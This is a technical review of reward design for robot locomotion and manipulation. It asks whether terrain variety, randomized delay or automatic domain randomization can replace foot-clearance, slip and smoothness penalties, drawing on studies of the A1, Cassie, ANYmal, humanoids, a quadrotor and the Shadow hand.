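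Heess and colleagues also trained the walker and the quadruped on flat ground with the same reward. On floors with altered friction, rubble or slopes, the policies trained on hurdles did better in some cases than those trained on flat ground. So training on varied terrain can help a policy handle friction that was absent from training. The experiment doesn't show whether a clearance reward on flat ground would have helped as much, because the reward never changed.

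The humanoid was less successful. Its gaits varied widely between training runs with identical settings, and many looked odd. Heess and colleagues do not claim that varied environments are sufficient.

They also point out that a policy can only learn to clear an obstacle if it sometimes gets over one by chance. Their walker learned faster when the hurdles grew taller along the course than when high and low hurdles came in random order. This suggests that a clearance reward could also be used to encourage the robot to lift its feet before it has ever cleared a step. Starting training on easy terrain may serve the same purpose.

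The first hardware evidence comes from the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped that Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained with Rapid Motor Adaptation. In simulation, the policy receives an encoded description of the friction, payload and motor strength. A second network then learns to estimate this description from the last half second of movement, so the real robot can adapt as it walks.

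Kumar and colleagues say they used uneven terrain in place of the foot-clearance reward and random pushes of earlier work. Their reward has no clearance or air-time term. It increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and penalizes sideways motion and turning, mechanical work, ground impact, changes in torque, large actions, joint speed, tilt, vertical motion and foot slip.

"RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" kept the slip penalty even though friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training. The penalty is 0.8 times the squared speed of each foot in contact. At full speed, the forward reward is 20 × 0.35 = 7 per step. If all four feet slid at 0.35 m/s, the penalty would be 0.39, less than 6% of the forward reward. A penalty this small can still favor the gait that slips less when two gaits are equally fast.

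Adaptation may be one reason to keep the slip penalty. A policy that can identify the friction, like the policy with memory in the earlier example, can slide its feet on floors where sliding is harmless and step properly elsewhere. The slip penalty removes that option. Kumar and colleagues used the same reward for all the learned methods they compared, so they did not test what happens without the penalty.

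On hardware, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. It never failed on sand, mud or tall vegetation. It succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down the stairs of a hiking trail, although training included no stairs. These results show that an A1 can walk slowly over rough ground without a clearance reward, but not whether one would have raised the success rate on the stairs.

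Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, dropped the slip penalty as well. For a target speed v\*, their reward is

r = −20|vₓ − v\*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20v\*

Here v_y is sideways speed, ω is the turning rate, and τ·q̇ is the mechanical power of the motors. The last term is a bonus for not falling. When the robot stands still, the speed term and the bonus add up to zero, so it gains nothing by not walking.

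Separate policies for three speeds, trained on gently uneven ground with friction from 0.6 to 1.2, learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bound at 1.5 m/s. The real A1 used the same gaits, at average speeds of 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 m/s over three trials per gait.

When Fu and colleagues removed the uneven ground and kept the reward, all 10 training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. The friction range apparently stayed in place. If so, randomizing friction was not enough to produce a sound gait. When they instead removed the energy term, the feet tapped the ground at high frequency, which they judged unfit for hardware. On the A1, replacing the foot terms therefore took both uneven ground and an energy penalty.

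They report that foot slip fell during training although no term penalized it, as did torque, joint speed and other commonly penalized quantities. This shows that saving energy and avoiding slip go together. They did not test adding a foot term, however, so a slip penalty might have reduced slip further.

For rocks and loose planks, Fu and colleagues trained a slow policy on sharper terrain, with the wide friction range of Rapid Motor Adaptation. They note in their appendix that they can add that method's extra penalties there, such as the one on ground impact, because complex terrain can quickly damage the robot. They add that these penalties do not cause the robot's irregular gait on such ground. The clear evidence for a reward without foot terms is therefore limited to the gentler ground. Rougher terrain may remove the need for a clearance reward while making a penalty on hard landings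 more useful.

### Cassie on stairs

In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Siekmann, Green and colleagues trained the two-legged robot Cassie to climb stairs without cameras. They added random stairs to a training set-up for flat ground and left the reward unchanged. Each staircase had one to eight steps, 10 to 21 cm high, and friction varied from 0.5 to 1.1.

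Policies trained on stairs lifted the robot's feet much higher and brought them down more steeply than policies trained on flat ground, although no reward term encouraged either behavior. On a real outdoor staircase, one of the stair-trained policies succeeded in 8 of 10 ascents and all 10 descents.

The flat-ground reward already depended heavily on the feet, so this is not a case of stairs replacing foot rewards. A clock signal tells the policy when each foot should be in the air. For each foot, the reward penalizes force when the foot should be swinging and movement when it should be standing. These four terms make up 56% of the total weight. They already require Cassie to lift its feet and not slide them, and the stairs only determined how high it had to lift them.

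Siekmann and colleagues report an ablation in a footnote, without figures. Their first successful version had more complex reward functions and extra inputs, and removing these did no harm. This supports leaving out stair-specific terms, but not the timed foot terms, which they kept.

The higher steps use more energy. On flat ground at 1 m/s in simulation, the stair-trained policies used 21% more energy per metre than policies trained without stairs. Siekmann and colleagues also trained policies with an extra input indicating whether stairs were within a metre. When this input showed no stairs, the extra energy use almost disappeared. A policy that can recognize easy ground returns to a gait that uses less energy there, so varied terrain doesn't enforce high steps everywhere the way a fixed clearance reward does.

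Cassie still tended to trip on slatted stairs, which have no solid face to bump against, even when training included them. Robots that can see the stairs now do much better. *StairMaster* (2026) reports that a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a depth camera, trained with rewards designed for broken ground, climbed hollow stairs in 93% of 30 trials at a 37° slope and 63% at 55°.

### Controllers that keep foot terms

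In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) kept a reward for foot clearance while training on some of the most varied ground of the period. They adjusted the terrain during training to keep it difficult but passable. The clearance term measures the share of swinging feet that are higher than every scanned point of the ground around them. It adds at most 0.01 per step, a fifth of the maximum reward for moving in the commanded direction.

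Their controller also has foot lifting built in. A generator moves each foot up and down by 20 cm in a regular rhythm, and the policy adds corrections. To shuffle, the policy would have to cancel this motion. ANYmal robots running the controller completed four one-hour missions in a robotics competition without a fall, and they walked through mud, snow and rubble. Although no reward term specified this reflex, when a front foot caught on a step, the policy raised it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm instead of 12.9 cm.

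Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal with a foot clearance reward but no slip penalty, and it crossed a wet whiteboard. Kumar and colleagues used a slip penalty but no clearance reward, and their robot also walked outdoors. So for each term, at least one robot has managed on difficult ground without it. But the robots, speeds and controllers differed, and neither group removed the term it had kept. The ablations by Lee and colleagues tested memory, the training method and the terrain schedule.

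| Study | Robot and speed | Friction in training | Ground in training | Clearance, air-time or slip terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heess and colleagues | Three simulated bodies | Not varied | Hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | A1, up to 0.35 m/s | 0.05 to 4.5 | Uneven | Slip |
| Fu and colleagues, gentle ground | A1, 0.375 to 1.5 m/s | 0.6 to 1.2 | Slightly uneven | None |
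| Fu and colleagues, rough ground | A1, 0.375 m/s | 0.05 to 4.5 | Sharper bumps | None in the basic reward, extra penalties optional |
| Siekmann and colleagues | Cassie, up to 1.5 m/s | 0.5 to 1.1 | Stairs of 10 to 21 cm | Timed foot force and foot speed |
| Lee and colleagues | ANYmal, rewarded up to 0.6 m/s | Averages 0.7, or 0.3 on slippery hills | Hills, steps up to 30 cm, stairs up to 20 cm | Clearance |

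Many recent controllers keep all of these terms. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives a quadruped's air-time and clearance rewards a weight of 5, the same as its reward for following the commanded speed, and adds a slip penalty. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) has air-time, slip and two clearance terms. *FT-WBC* (2026), on a legged robot with an arm, includes a slip penalty and a clearance term to avoid low swings.

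Humanoid projects also use reward terms for the feet. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) penalizes sliding and deviations from a target swing height. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) has terms for air time, sliding and stumbling. Even a recipe that trains a humanoid in only 15 minutes keeps a foot-height term.

The popularity of a reward term is weak evidence that robots need it, since designers often start from an existing reward. *MARG* (2025), which trains quadrupeds to cross gaps, uses an air-time reward to help the robot move over uneven ground. Its formula is the same one that Rudin and colleagues published, including the 0.5-second threshold.

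Some foot terms do something that rough ground doesn't. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) uses a clearance reward with a target of 5 cm above the terrain, which also keeps the robot from lifting its feet needlessly high. Obstacles discourage only low steps, so discouraging high ones requires an energy penalty or a term like this one.

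Designers have added other terms for difficult terrain that concern where the foot lands. *PointWalker* (2026) penalizes steps on edges, and also uses a slip penalty and a target path for the swinging foot. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) penalizes each foot by how much of it hangs over a hole or an edge, and adds a foot-acceleration penalty for landings. A foot half off a stepping stone will often hold, so the robot may fall only occasionally. The task reward then gives the policy little information about which steps were risky, whereas the overhang penalty scores every step.

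*GRAFT* (2026) adapts an existing walking controller to rough terrain by learning corrections to it. It explains that the rewards for making progress and not falling give the policy an incentive to correct the controller when it fails, while added penalties on low foot swings and bad foot placement shape those corrections.

### An ablation on stairs

In *PGTT*, Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) removed foot terms and compared the results. They trained a quadruped on random stairs of increasing difficulty, and randomized friction, masses and motor gains. A clock assigns each foot a swing phase. During that phase, one reward term is largest when the foot follows a smooth curve that peaks higher when the nearby ground is more uneven, and another term penalizes the foot for touching the ground.

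On stairs with 7 cm steps, the full reward gave a success rate of 83.4%. Removing the foot-height reward lowered the rate to 75.5%, which is about 50% more failures. Removing the contact penalty lowered it negligibly, to 82.6%.

Removing the contact penalty changed little, probably because a foot that follows the height curve is off the ground anyway. Ntagkas and colleagues removed it from a reward that still had another term for lifting the feet, so the result doesn't show that varied ground made the penalty unnecessary. Removing the height reward hurt performance more, even though the robot trained on stairs with randomized friction. The policy still climbed three quarters of the time without it, so varied ground seems to have provided much of the incentive to lift the feet, and the explicit reward made the policy more reliable.

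### Which foot terms can go

The evidence that varied ground can replace a foot reward is strongest for the clearance reward. Without one, the A1 walked at up to about 0.35 m/s on rough ground and up to 1.5 m/s on gentler ground. The terrain was probably responsible, because the same reward function failed in Fu and colleagues' flat-ground runs. On stairs, the PGTT result is a reason to keep a height term if a few percentage points of reliability matter. The A1 results apply equally to the air-time reward, which neither A1 project used.

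A slip penalty is not always necessary either. The A1 managed without one on gentle ground, as did ANYmal at modest speeds on rough ground. It is much less clear that randomized friction was the reason, because the A1 had a strong energy penalty, ANYmal had a built-in stepping motion, and neither project compared fixed with randomized friction.

For two-legged robots, the hardware tests support only one omission: extra reward terms for stairs can be left out at speeds up to 1.5 m/s if the reward already controls the timing of foot contact. None of these projects ran a two-legged robot on hardware without any foot terms, or a four-legged robot at 1.5 m/s on rough ground without them. Nothing has been shown to replace penalties for stepping on edges and holes, on any robot.

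## Does randomized delay make smoothness penalties unnecessary?

Randomized delay can stop a policy from overcorrecting so hard that the robot shakes and falls over. It does much less to prevent small, fast vibrations that leave the robot standing. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a humanoid with random delay and no smoothness term, and the real robot vibrated and failed to walk. At least one small quadruped has managed without such a term, but its training used an energy penalty and a simulator based on careful measurements.

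### Why exact motors encourage shaking

In a basic simulator, a motor instantly delivers whatever torque the policy commands, and the sensors report the result without lag. The quickest way to correct a lean is then to push as hard as possible one way and reverse at exactly the right moment, which control theorists call bang-bang control. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He et al., 2024) compares the jitter of policies trained with idealized motors to this kind of control. Such a policy loses nothing by reversing at every step, because each push arrives when it is needed.

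On a real robot, the motor takes time to build up torque and the measurement is some milliseconds old. By the time a hard corrective push takes effect, the robot may already be moving back, so the push carries it too far. The policy then overcorrects again for the lean in the other direction.

Tan and colleagues attribute the real Minitaur's oscillation partly to the simulator's instant feedback, which makes the range of stable controllers much larger in simulation than on hardware. They also attribute it to the motor model in their simulator, Bullet, which calculates the torque needed to put the joint in the right place at the end of the time step. The real motor controller can only use the joint's current position, so high motor gains that are stable in Bullet can cause oscillation on the robot.

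### A correction that arrives late

A one-line example shows how delay limits the strength of a correction. Let x be the lean of a robot, and let the controller push back against the lean it measured d steps ago, with gain k:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With no delay, a gain of 1 cancels any lean in one step. With one step of delay, the same gain makes the lean repeat the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. With two steps of delay, the swings grow, reaching 4 after ten steps and −7 after fourteen.

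To find where stability ends, try a lean that swings forever without growing or shrinking, x(t) = e^(iωt). Substituting it gives

e^(iω) − 1 = −k·e^(−iωd)

The left side has size 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal k. As k rises from zero, the directions of the two sides first agree at ω = π/(2d+1). The controller is therefore stable for

0 < k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

In the table, the best gain is the one that minimizes the sum of squared leans after a single disturbance.

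| Delay in steps | Gain must stay below | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 0.62 | 0.36 |

If training draws the delay d from 0, 1 and 2 steps at the start of each episode, any gain of 0.62 or more has an infinite average cost, even if the two-step delay is rare. Randomization therefore rules out high gains without any penalty on the commands.

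In the fixed simulator with no delay, an action-rate penalty can have the same effect. Starting from a command of zero, the squared changes in command add up to 2k²/(2−k), and the squared leans add up to 1/(k(2−k)). With a weight w on the first sum, the best gain is k when

w = (1−k) / (k³(4−k))

A weight of 0.48 lowers the gain to 0.62, and a weight of 3.8 lowers it to 0.36. An engineer who randomizes the delay over these three values could drop a penalty of that size and get the same gain.

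This holds only for a controller that responds to a single measured lean. A policy with a memory of its recent commands can add up the corrections that have not yet taken effect and command only what is still needed. If it also has the value of d, it can cancel the whole lean in one abrupt push, d+1 steps after the disturbance, and remain stable. When the delay stays constant for an episode, a policy with memory can infer d, much as it could identify friction in the earlier example. Many policies receive their previous command as an input, so random delay may restrain them less than the formula implies.

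### Vibration that delay leaves alone

Suppose the controller with a gain of 0.36 also adds a small command that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05. The lean vibrates by about 0.03 with a delay of zero or two steps and by 0.02 with a delay of one. The vibration doesn't grow in any of the three simulators, and it adds less than 0.001 per step to the squared lean. But at 50 commands a second, the motor reverses 50 times a second, which heats the windings and works the gears back and forth. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) lists wear and safety hazards as consequences of such fluctuating commands.

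The task reward barely discourages this vibration, so even a slight gain elsewhere, such as from a foot that creeps forward, would outweigh the lost reward. An action-rate penalty penalizes the vibration directly. The alternating command changes by 0.1 at every step, so its squared change is 0.01, about ten times the squared lean it causes.

Delay is also an incomplete model of a slow motor, because it postpones a fast vibration without weakening it as a real motor would. If a motor closes a fifth of the gap between its actual and commanded torque at each step, a command that switches sign at every step produces only a ninth of the commanded torque. A policy that depends on vibration to move, like the gliding humanoid described earlier, could still work in a simulator with random delay and fail on the robot. Randomizing how quickly the motors respond addresses that exploit more directly.

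### Two ways of asking for smoothness

"Action-rate penalty" can refer to several formulas that discourage different things. Rudin and colleagues square the change in the command between steps. Other designers use the magnitude of that change, or add the second difference, aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, which measures how much the change differs from the previous one. The table shows all three for a 20-step motion of one joint that starts and ends at rest.

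| Motion | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes | Sum of second differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sweep through 0.4 rad | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| One jump of 0.4 rad | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Flip by 0.4 rad at every step | 8 | 3.2 | 16 |

Summing the absolute changes between consecutive commands discourages repeated reversals, but penalizes a sudden jump no more than a gentle sweep of the same size. Squaring each change before summing penalizes the jump more, but makes the appropriate weight depend on the control rate. If the policy issues commands twice as often, a sweep that took 20 steps takes 40 steps of half the size, and its penalty falls by half.

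Chen, He and colleagues replace these terms by a limit on the network itself. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Their method, Lipschitz-constrained policies, encourages this by maximizing

J(π) − λ·E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ]

where π(a|s) is the probability density of command a when the policy observes s, and the gradient measures how strongly that density depends on the observation. In the lean example, a policy that commands −kx plus random exploration of standard deviation σ incurs an average penalty of k²/σ². The method thus penalizes the gain directly. Training can also compute how each network weight affects this penalty, whereas it has to estimate the effect of an action-rate penalty from trial and error.

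The coefficient λ still has to be tuned. In simulation, a λ of 0.001 sometimes left jitter that Chen, He and colleagues considered dangerous on hardware, and 0.01 made the robot sluggish and cut the task score from 26 to 16. They settled on 0.002, which worked on four different humanoids without retuning.

### Minitaur's delay

Tan and colleagues measured a lag of 15 to 19 ms between a command from Minitaur's policy and the reported movement, and randomized it from 0 to 40 ms. They also varied motor strength by 20% either way and motor friction from 0 to 0.05 newton-metres. The policy ran 150 to 200 times a second, so a 40 ms lag is six to eight steps, which would limit the gain in the lean example to about 0.2.

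For each comparison, they trained 100 controllers, picked the three with the best simulated scores, and ran each three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the basic simulator performed poorly on hardware, even when training included random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons. Controllers trained with the pushes, a better motor model and a realistic delay did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving out either the better motor model or the delay made them fail.

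Randomization narrowed the remaining gap. In the most successful set of nine runs, the robot trotted more than three metres and stayed upright for the full six seconds or so every time. But Tan and colleagues reported the effects of random physics and random pushes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from varying the delay rather than from simulating it at all.

Minitaur's reward had no action-rate penalty, but its energy term penalized vigorous vibration. In the trotting tests, the policy was also limited to corrections of up to 0.25 radians on a fixed rhythmic motion. The result shows that a policy can transfer to a real robot without an explicit smoothness penalty, but six seconds of trotting is too short to reveal much about wear.

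### Random forces instead of random delay

Random pushes did not fix Minitaur's controllers, and the lean example suggests why. If an independent push of variance s² hits the robot at every step and there is no delay, the average squared lean is s²/(k(2−k)). Stronger pushes increase this by the same factor at every gain k, so the best gain is still 1. A constant force of size b that lasts the whole episode adds b²/k² to the squared lean, so a stronger correction works better. If b equals s, the best gain rises to about 1.3.

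Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues replaced most randomization with random forces in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2024). Half of their simulated robots received a new random torque at each joint on every step of the motor controller. The other half received a torque offset that stayed constant for the episode. They argue that the changing torques imitate delay, friction and inertia, because a push can make a joint reach its target earlier or later, depending on its direction. The constant offsets imitate extra payload or a shifted joint.

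Campanaro and colleagues tested the resulting ANYmal policies on random stairs in a second simulator. These policies often matched, and sometimes beat, one trained with a learned motor model and extensive randomization. The real ANYmal and Unitree A1 robots then walked too, although the A1's motors have considerable delay. When the researchers also pushed the body with random forces above 5 newtons during training, ANYmal learned to hop on all four legs. Hopping made it robust to disturbances but wasted energy and was unfit for hardware.

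The paper lists no reward terms or weights, so we can't tell from it whether random forces replaced a smoothness penalty. Random torques speed a joint up as often as they slow it down, so they seem a poor substitute for delay in discouraging high gains. A smoothness penalty may have discouraged them instead.

The method did worse on TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kg and has motors that are hard to model because of their high gear ratio. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary domain randomization and with a new method. The new method computes a disturbing torque from the robot's current state, using a neural network with new random weights in each training episode. The torque therefore changes with the robot's motion, as the error from a badly modelled gearbox would. In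 half of the simulations, the method adds as much as 50 newton-metres at the joints.

On hardware, all of their own policies walked, as did two of the three trained with ordinary randomization. All the policies trained with Campanaro and colleagues' method failed, although in simulation they had handled unexpected joint stiffness better than those trained with ordinary randomization.

All three methods randomized delay from 0 to 10 ms, a little over one control step, and kept the gradient penalty at 0.002 and an energy term in the reward. Cha and colleagues did not train without these terms, so their comparison shows that the type of disturbance matters when smoothness terms are present, but not whether a better disturbance makes those terms unnecessary.

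### Wide ranges in place of a motor model

In *Loco-Loco-RL*, Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026) put randomization to a harder test on a small humanoid, the Robotis OP3, because they did not model its motors first. They varied its joint friction, rotor inertia, maximum torque and maximum speed by 50% either way, and delayed commands by up to 20 ms, one control cycle. The policy transferred to the robot and followed changing speed commands, although it responded less strongly than commanded.

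Its reward still contained nearly every common smoothness term. The weights were 0.6 on the change in the command, 0.175 on its size, 0.0005 on torque, 0.000025 on joint acceleration and 0.0025 on joint speed. A change of size 1 in the command reduced the reward by 0.6, while following the commanded speed added at most 7. Dowdy and colleagues attribute the weak response to the difficulty of balancing a small humanoid. The smoothness penalties or the wide ranges could also explain it, but they ran no ablation to separate these causes.

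Randomizing other parameters doesn't make up for a bad motor model. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* varied foot friction, body mass and starting positions by 5 to 20% on a Unitree Go1, but transfer to the real robot remained difficult until training used a learned model of the motors. By contrast, *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), which tests latency on the quadruped Laikago, cites several robots that transferred without any randomized physics.

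### Removing the smoothness term

The ablation by Shin and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether randomized delay is enough. They randomized the delay from 2 to 10 ms and the motor constant, which relates current to torque, by ±20%. The policy trained without a smoothness term shook on the real humanoid and failed to walk. They attribute this to simulated motors having unlimited bandwidth and no torque limits, and a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't correct either problem.

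This is good evidence that a short random delay is not enough to replace smoothness penalties on a humanoid. The delay may still help, since a policy trained without it might have needed a heavier penalty. To find out, someone would have to repeat the ablation with a fixed delay and with a wider random range, such as Minitaur's 40 ms.

Chen, He and colleagues ran a similar ablation in simulation, with domain randomization throughout. They measured jitter as the third derivative of the command.

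| Training | Jitter | Energy use | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

In those simulators, the policy without smoothing had the highest task score and 13 times the jitter of the Lipschitz-constrained policy. The paper does not state the randomization ranges or whether they included delay, so the result applies to the randomization it used as a whole, not to random delay in particular.

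### Smoothness and randomization on a quadrotor

Flying robots have no feet or gearboxes to complicate the comparison. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy*, trained policies for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, and tested them in real flight. Their reward is

r = r_task + λ·exp(−‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖)

where u is the commanded thrust and rotation rates. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so λ is the relative weight of smoothness. They chose 0.4. At 0.2 some fast flights failed, and higher values restricted the quadrotor's agility and made tracking worse.

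The smoothness penalty's formula mattered as well as its weight. On a fast figure-eight, policies penalized for changes in the command had an average tracking error of 5.1 cm, compared with 11 cm for policies penalized for the size of the command. Policies penalized for jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, failed at that speed. Policies that used a low-pass filter instead of a smoothness reward failed at every speed tested.

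Chen, Yu and colleagues then compared careful measurement with randomization, one parameter at a time, on a medium-speed figure-eight. With all parameters measured, the error was 2.8 cm. Randomizing any one of them by 30% raised the error to 5.0–6.6 cm. The table gives the error when the simulator's value was 30% too high.

| Parameter | Wrong value, fixed | Wrong value, randomized by 30% |
|---|---|---|
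| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Motor time constant | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Moment of inertia | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Mass | Failed | Failed |

The motor time constant is the closest of these parameters to a delay, and randomizing it brought no benefit. The quadrotor tolerated the wrong value even without randomization, so randomization could not have helped much. Chen, Yu and colleagues did not vary the smoothness weight and the randomization together, so their results don't show whether a wider randomization range would have made a weight of 0.2 safe. The results also give no reason to expect that it would.

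### Limits instead of weights

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to impose smoothness rather than ways to do without it. Humanoid projects such as *DAMP* (2026) still use the gradient penalty. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses the gradient limit to set how stiffly a humanoid should respond in a given task.

However, a single limit for all situations can rule out the best policy, since some situations call for a much sharper response than others (*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, 2026). Action-rate penalties can similarly interfere with fast movements. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a large action-rate penalty slowed learning but improved the imitation of most reference motions, though the policy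 could not learn a backflip at all.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smoothness terms in the reward with limits in physical units. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, commands to the arms may change by at most 5 radians per second and commands to the legs and waist by 20, with further limits on acceleration, torque and speed. As a joint approaches a limit, the training episode becomes more likely to end, which forfeits all later reward.

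They trained all their policies with domain randomization. In simulation, the policy with only a first-order action-rate penalty scored highest for following speed commands, at 39.0, and exceeded the limits in 5 to 8% of time steps. Adding a second-order penalty halved the rate at which leg commands changed and lowered the score to 36.0. The Lipschitz-constrained policy scored 30.7 and was rougher in the legs than the policy with both penalties. Chen, He and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the Lipschitz constraint, but such comparisons depend heavily on how well each team tunes the competing method.

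On the real G1, the limits cut the rate of change of the arm commands by 60% compared with the two penalties. Leg commands changed at almost the same rate with either method, but the legs used 27% less energy with the limits. One set of limits worked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes, whereas the policy with penalties shook in bursts on gravel. Panchal and colleagues still chose the limits by hand, using the measured motion of an existing policy, and expect that robots with different motors may need new ones.

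## What reward did automatic domain randomization need?

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) succeeded with a reward of only three terms, none of which penalized effort or jerky motion. OpenAI introduced ADR in 2019 to train a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube, but it had written the reward a year earlier for a hand whose randomization ranges engineers set manually. It reported no training runs with penalties added to either version. The project therefore shows that three terms can be enough when the randomization is very wide, but since the reward had no penalties before ADR, we can't conclude that ADR removed a need for them.

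### The reward from 2018

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered hand that moves its joints with tendons, to turn a block on its palm. When the block comes within 0.4 radians (23°) of the target orientation, a new target appears. The reward at each step is

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁ + 5 (if the block reaches the target) − 20 (if the block falls)

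where d is the angle between the block and its target. If a target is 90° away, the progress term adds up to about 1.17 by the time the goal counts as reached, so the whole goal is worth 6.17. A fall costs more than three such goals. It also ends the episode, so the policy loses the reward for all later goals.

The progress term is hard to exploit, because rocking the block back and forth earns nothing. But it also doesn't penalise a finger for shaking without moving the block. The only things in this reward that affect how roughly the hand moves are discounting, which favours speed, and the penalty for dropping the block, which favours care.

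Randomization can strengthen the incentive to handle the block carefully. Suppose that the hand reaches a goal every 4 seconds. With OpenAI's discount factor of 0.998 per 80 ms step, its discounted future rewards total about 59. A rough flick that saves one second on the next goal raises this total to about 60, whereas dropping the block loses all of it and subtracts another 20. The flick therefore raises the expected reward only if it adds less than about 2 percentage points to the risk of a drop. In a fixed simulator, the flick may never fail. If it drops the block in 5% of randomized simulators, it lowers the average reward, so the engineer doesn't need a penalty on rough motion to discourage it.

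As with the earlier exploits, a policy with memory may still use the flick where it is safe. A flick that strains a tendon without dropping the block also carries no penalty in any simulator.

Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the reward fixed and left out groups of randomizations. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand and counted consecutive goals, up to 50.

| Training | Mean goals | Median goals |
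|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No random physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added effects such as delay, backlash and random forces | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomizations | 1.1 | 0 |

With this reward, transfer depended on randomization. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not train with a smoothness or effort penalty in the basic simulator, so we can't tell whether such a penalty would have raised the median above zero.

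The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in the basic simulator, but about 100 years to perform as well with all randomizations. The engineers also spent months adjusting the randomization ranges by hand, work that ADR automated.

### How ADR widens a range

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, start training in a single simulator, calibrated against measurements of the real hand. Each physical parameter λᵢ has a lower edge φᵢᴸ and an upper edge φᵢᴴ, and training draws its value evenly from between them. At first the two edges are equal. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

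1. Draw a value for every parameter from its current range.
2. Pick one parameter at random and set it to its lower or upper edge, with equal probability.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and store the number of goals it reaches in a list for that edge.
4. Once the list holds 240 results, take their average and empty the list.
5. If the average is at least t_H = 20 goals, move the edge outward by 0.02. If it is at most t_L = 10, move the edge inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it in place.

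Half of the episodes test an edge in this way, and in the other half all parameters vary within their ranges. The policy learns from both.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the total amount of randomization by the ADR entropy,

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

where d is here the number of parameters. The unit is nats per dimension, and a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with the natural logarithm. A parameter whose range has width 1 contributes zero, and narrower ranges contribute negative amounts.

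Suppose there are two parameters, block size, which ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, and friction, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. The entropy is (log 0.5 + log 0.8)/2 = −0.458. The policy completes 240 episodes with block size at its upper edge and reaches 23 goals on average. Since 23 is above 20, the edge moves to 0.27, and the entropy rises to −0.439. An average of 8 goals would have moved the edge to 0.23 and lowered the entropy to −0.479. An average of 15 would have left both unchanged.

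The simulator converts these parameters into physical quantities. For block size, it multiplies the calibrated size by e^(0.15λ), so the update raises the largest size of a 5.5 cm block from 5.71 to 5.73 cm. By the end of training, the sizes ranged from 4.6 to 6.4 cm. ADR reached that upper limit by widening the edge about 50 times, which takes at least 12,000 test episodes for one edge of one parameter. Gravity ended between 6 and 14 m/s², and the block's mass between 23 and 179 grams. The manual ranges used in 2018 varied size by only 5% and mass by 50% in either direction.

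Entropy is only a rough measure of difficulty because its formula depends just on the widths of the parameter ranges. Widening a range by 0.02 may hardly matter for one parameter but make the task much harder for another. Entropy values are therefore not comparable between projects that define their parameters differently.

With ADR, engineers no longer had to choose the final ranges, but they still chose which parameters to vary, how to scale them, what counts as success and what to reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), therefore goes too far in claiming that ADR removes the need for domain knowledge.

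### Results on the block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block task. The table shows how many consecutive goals each policy achieved on the real hand, again up to 50, in ten trials per policy. The simulated scores come from 500 trials in simulators that used the manual randomization ranges.

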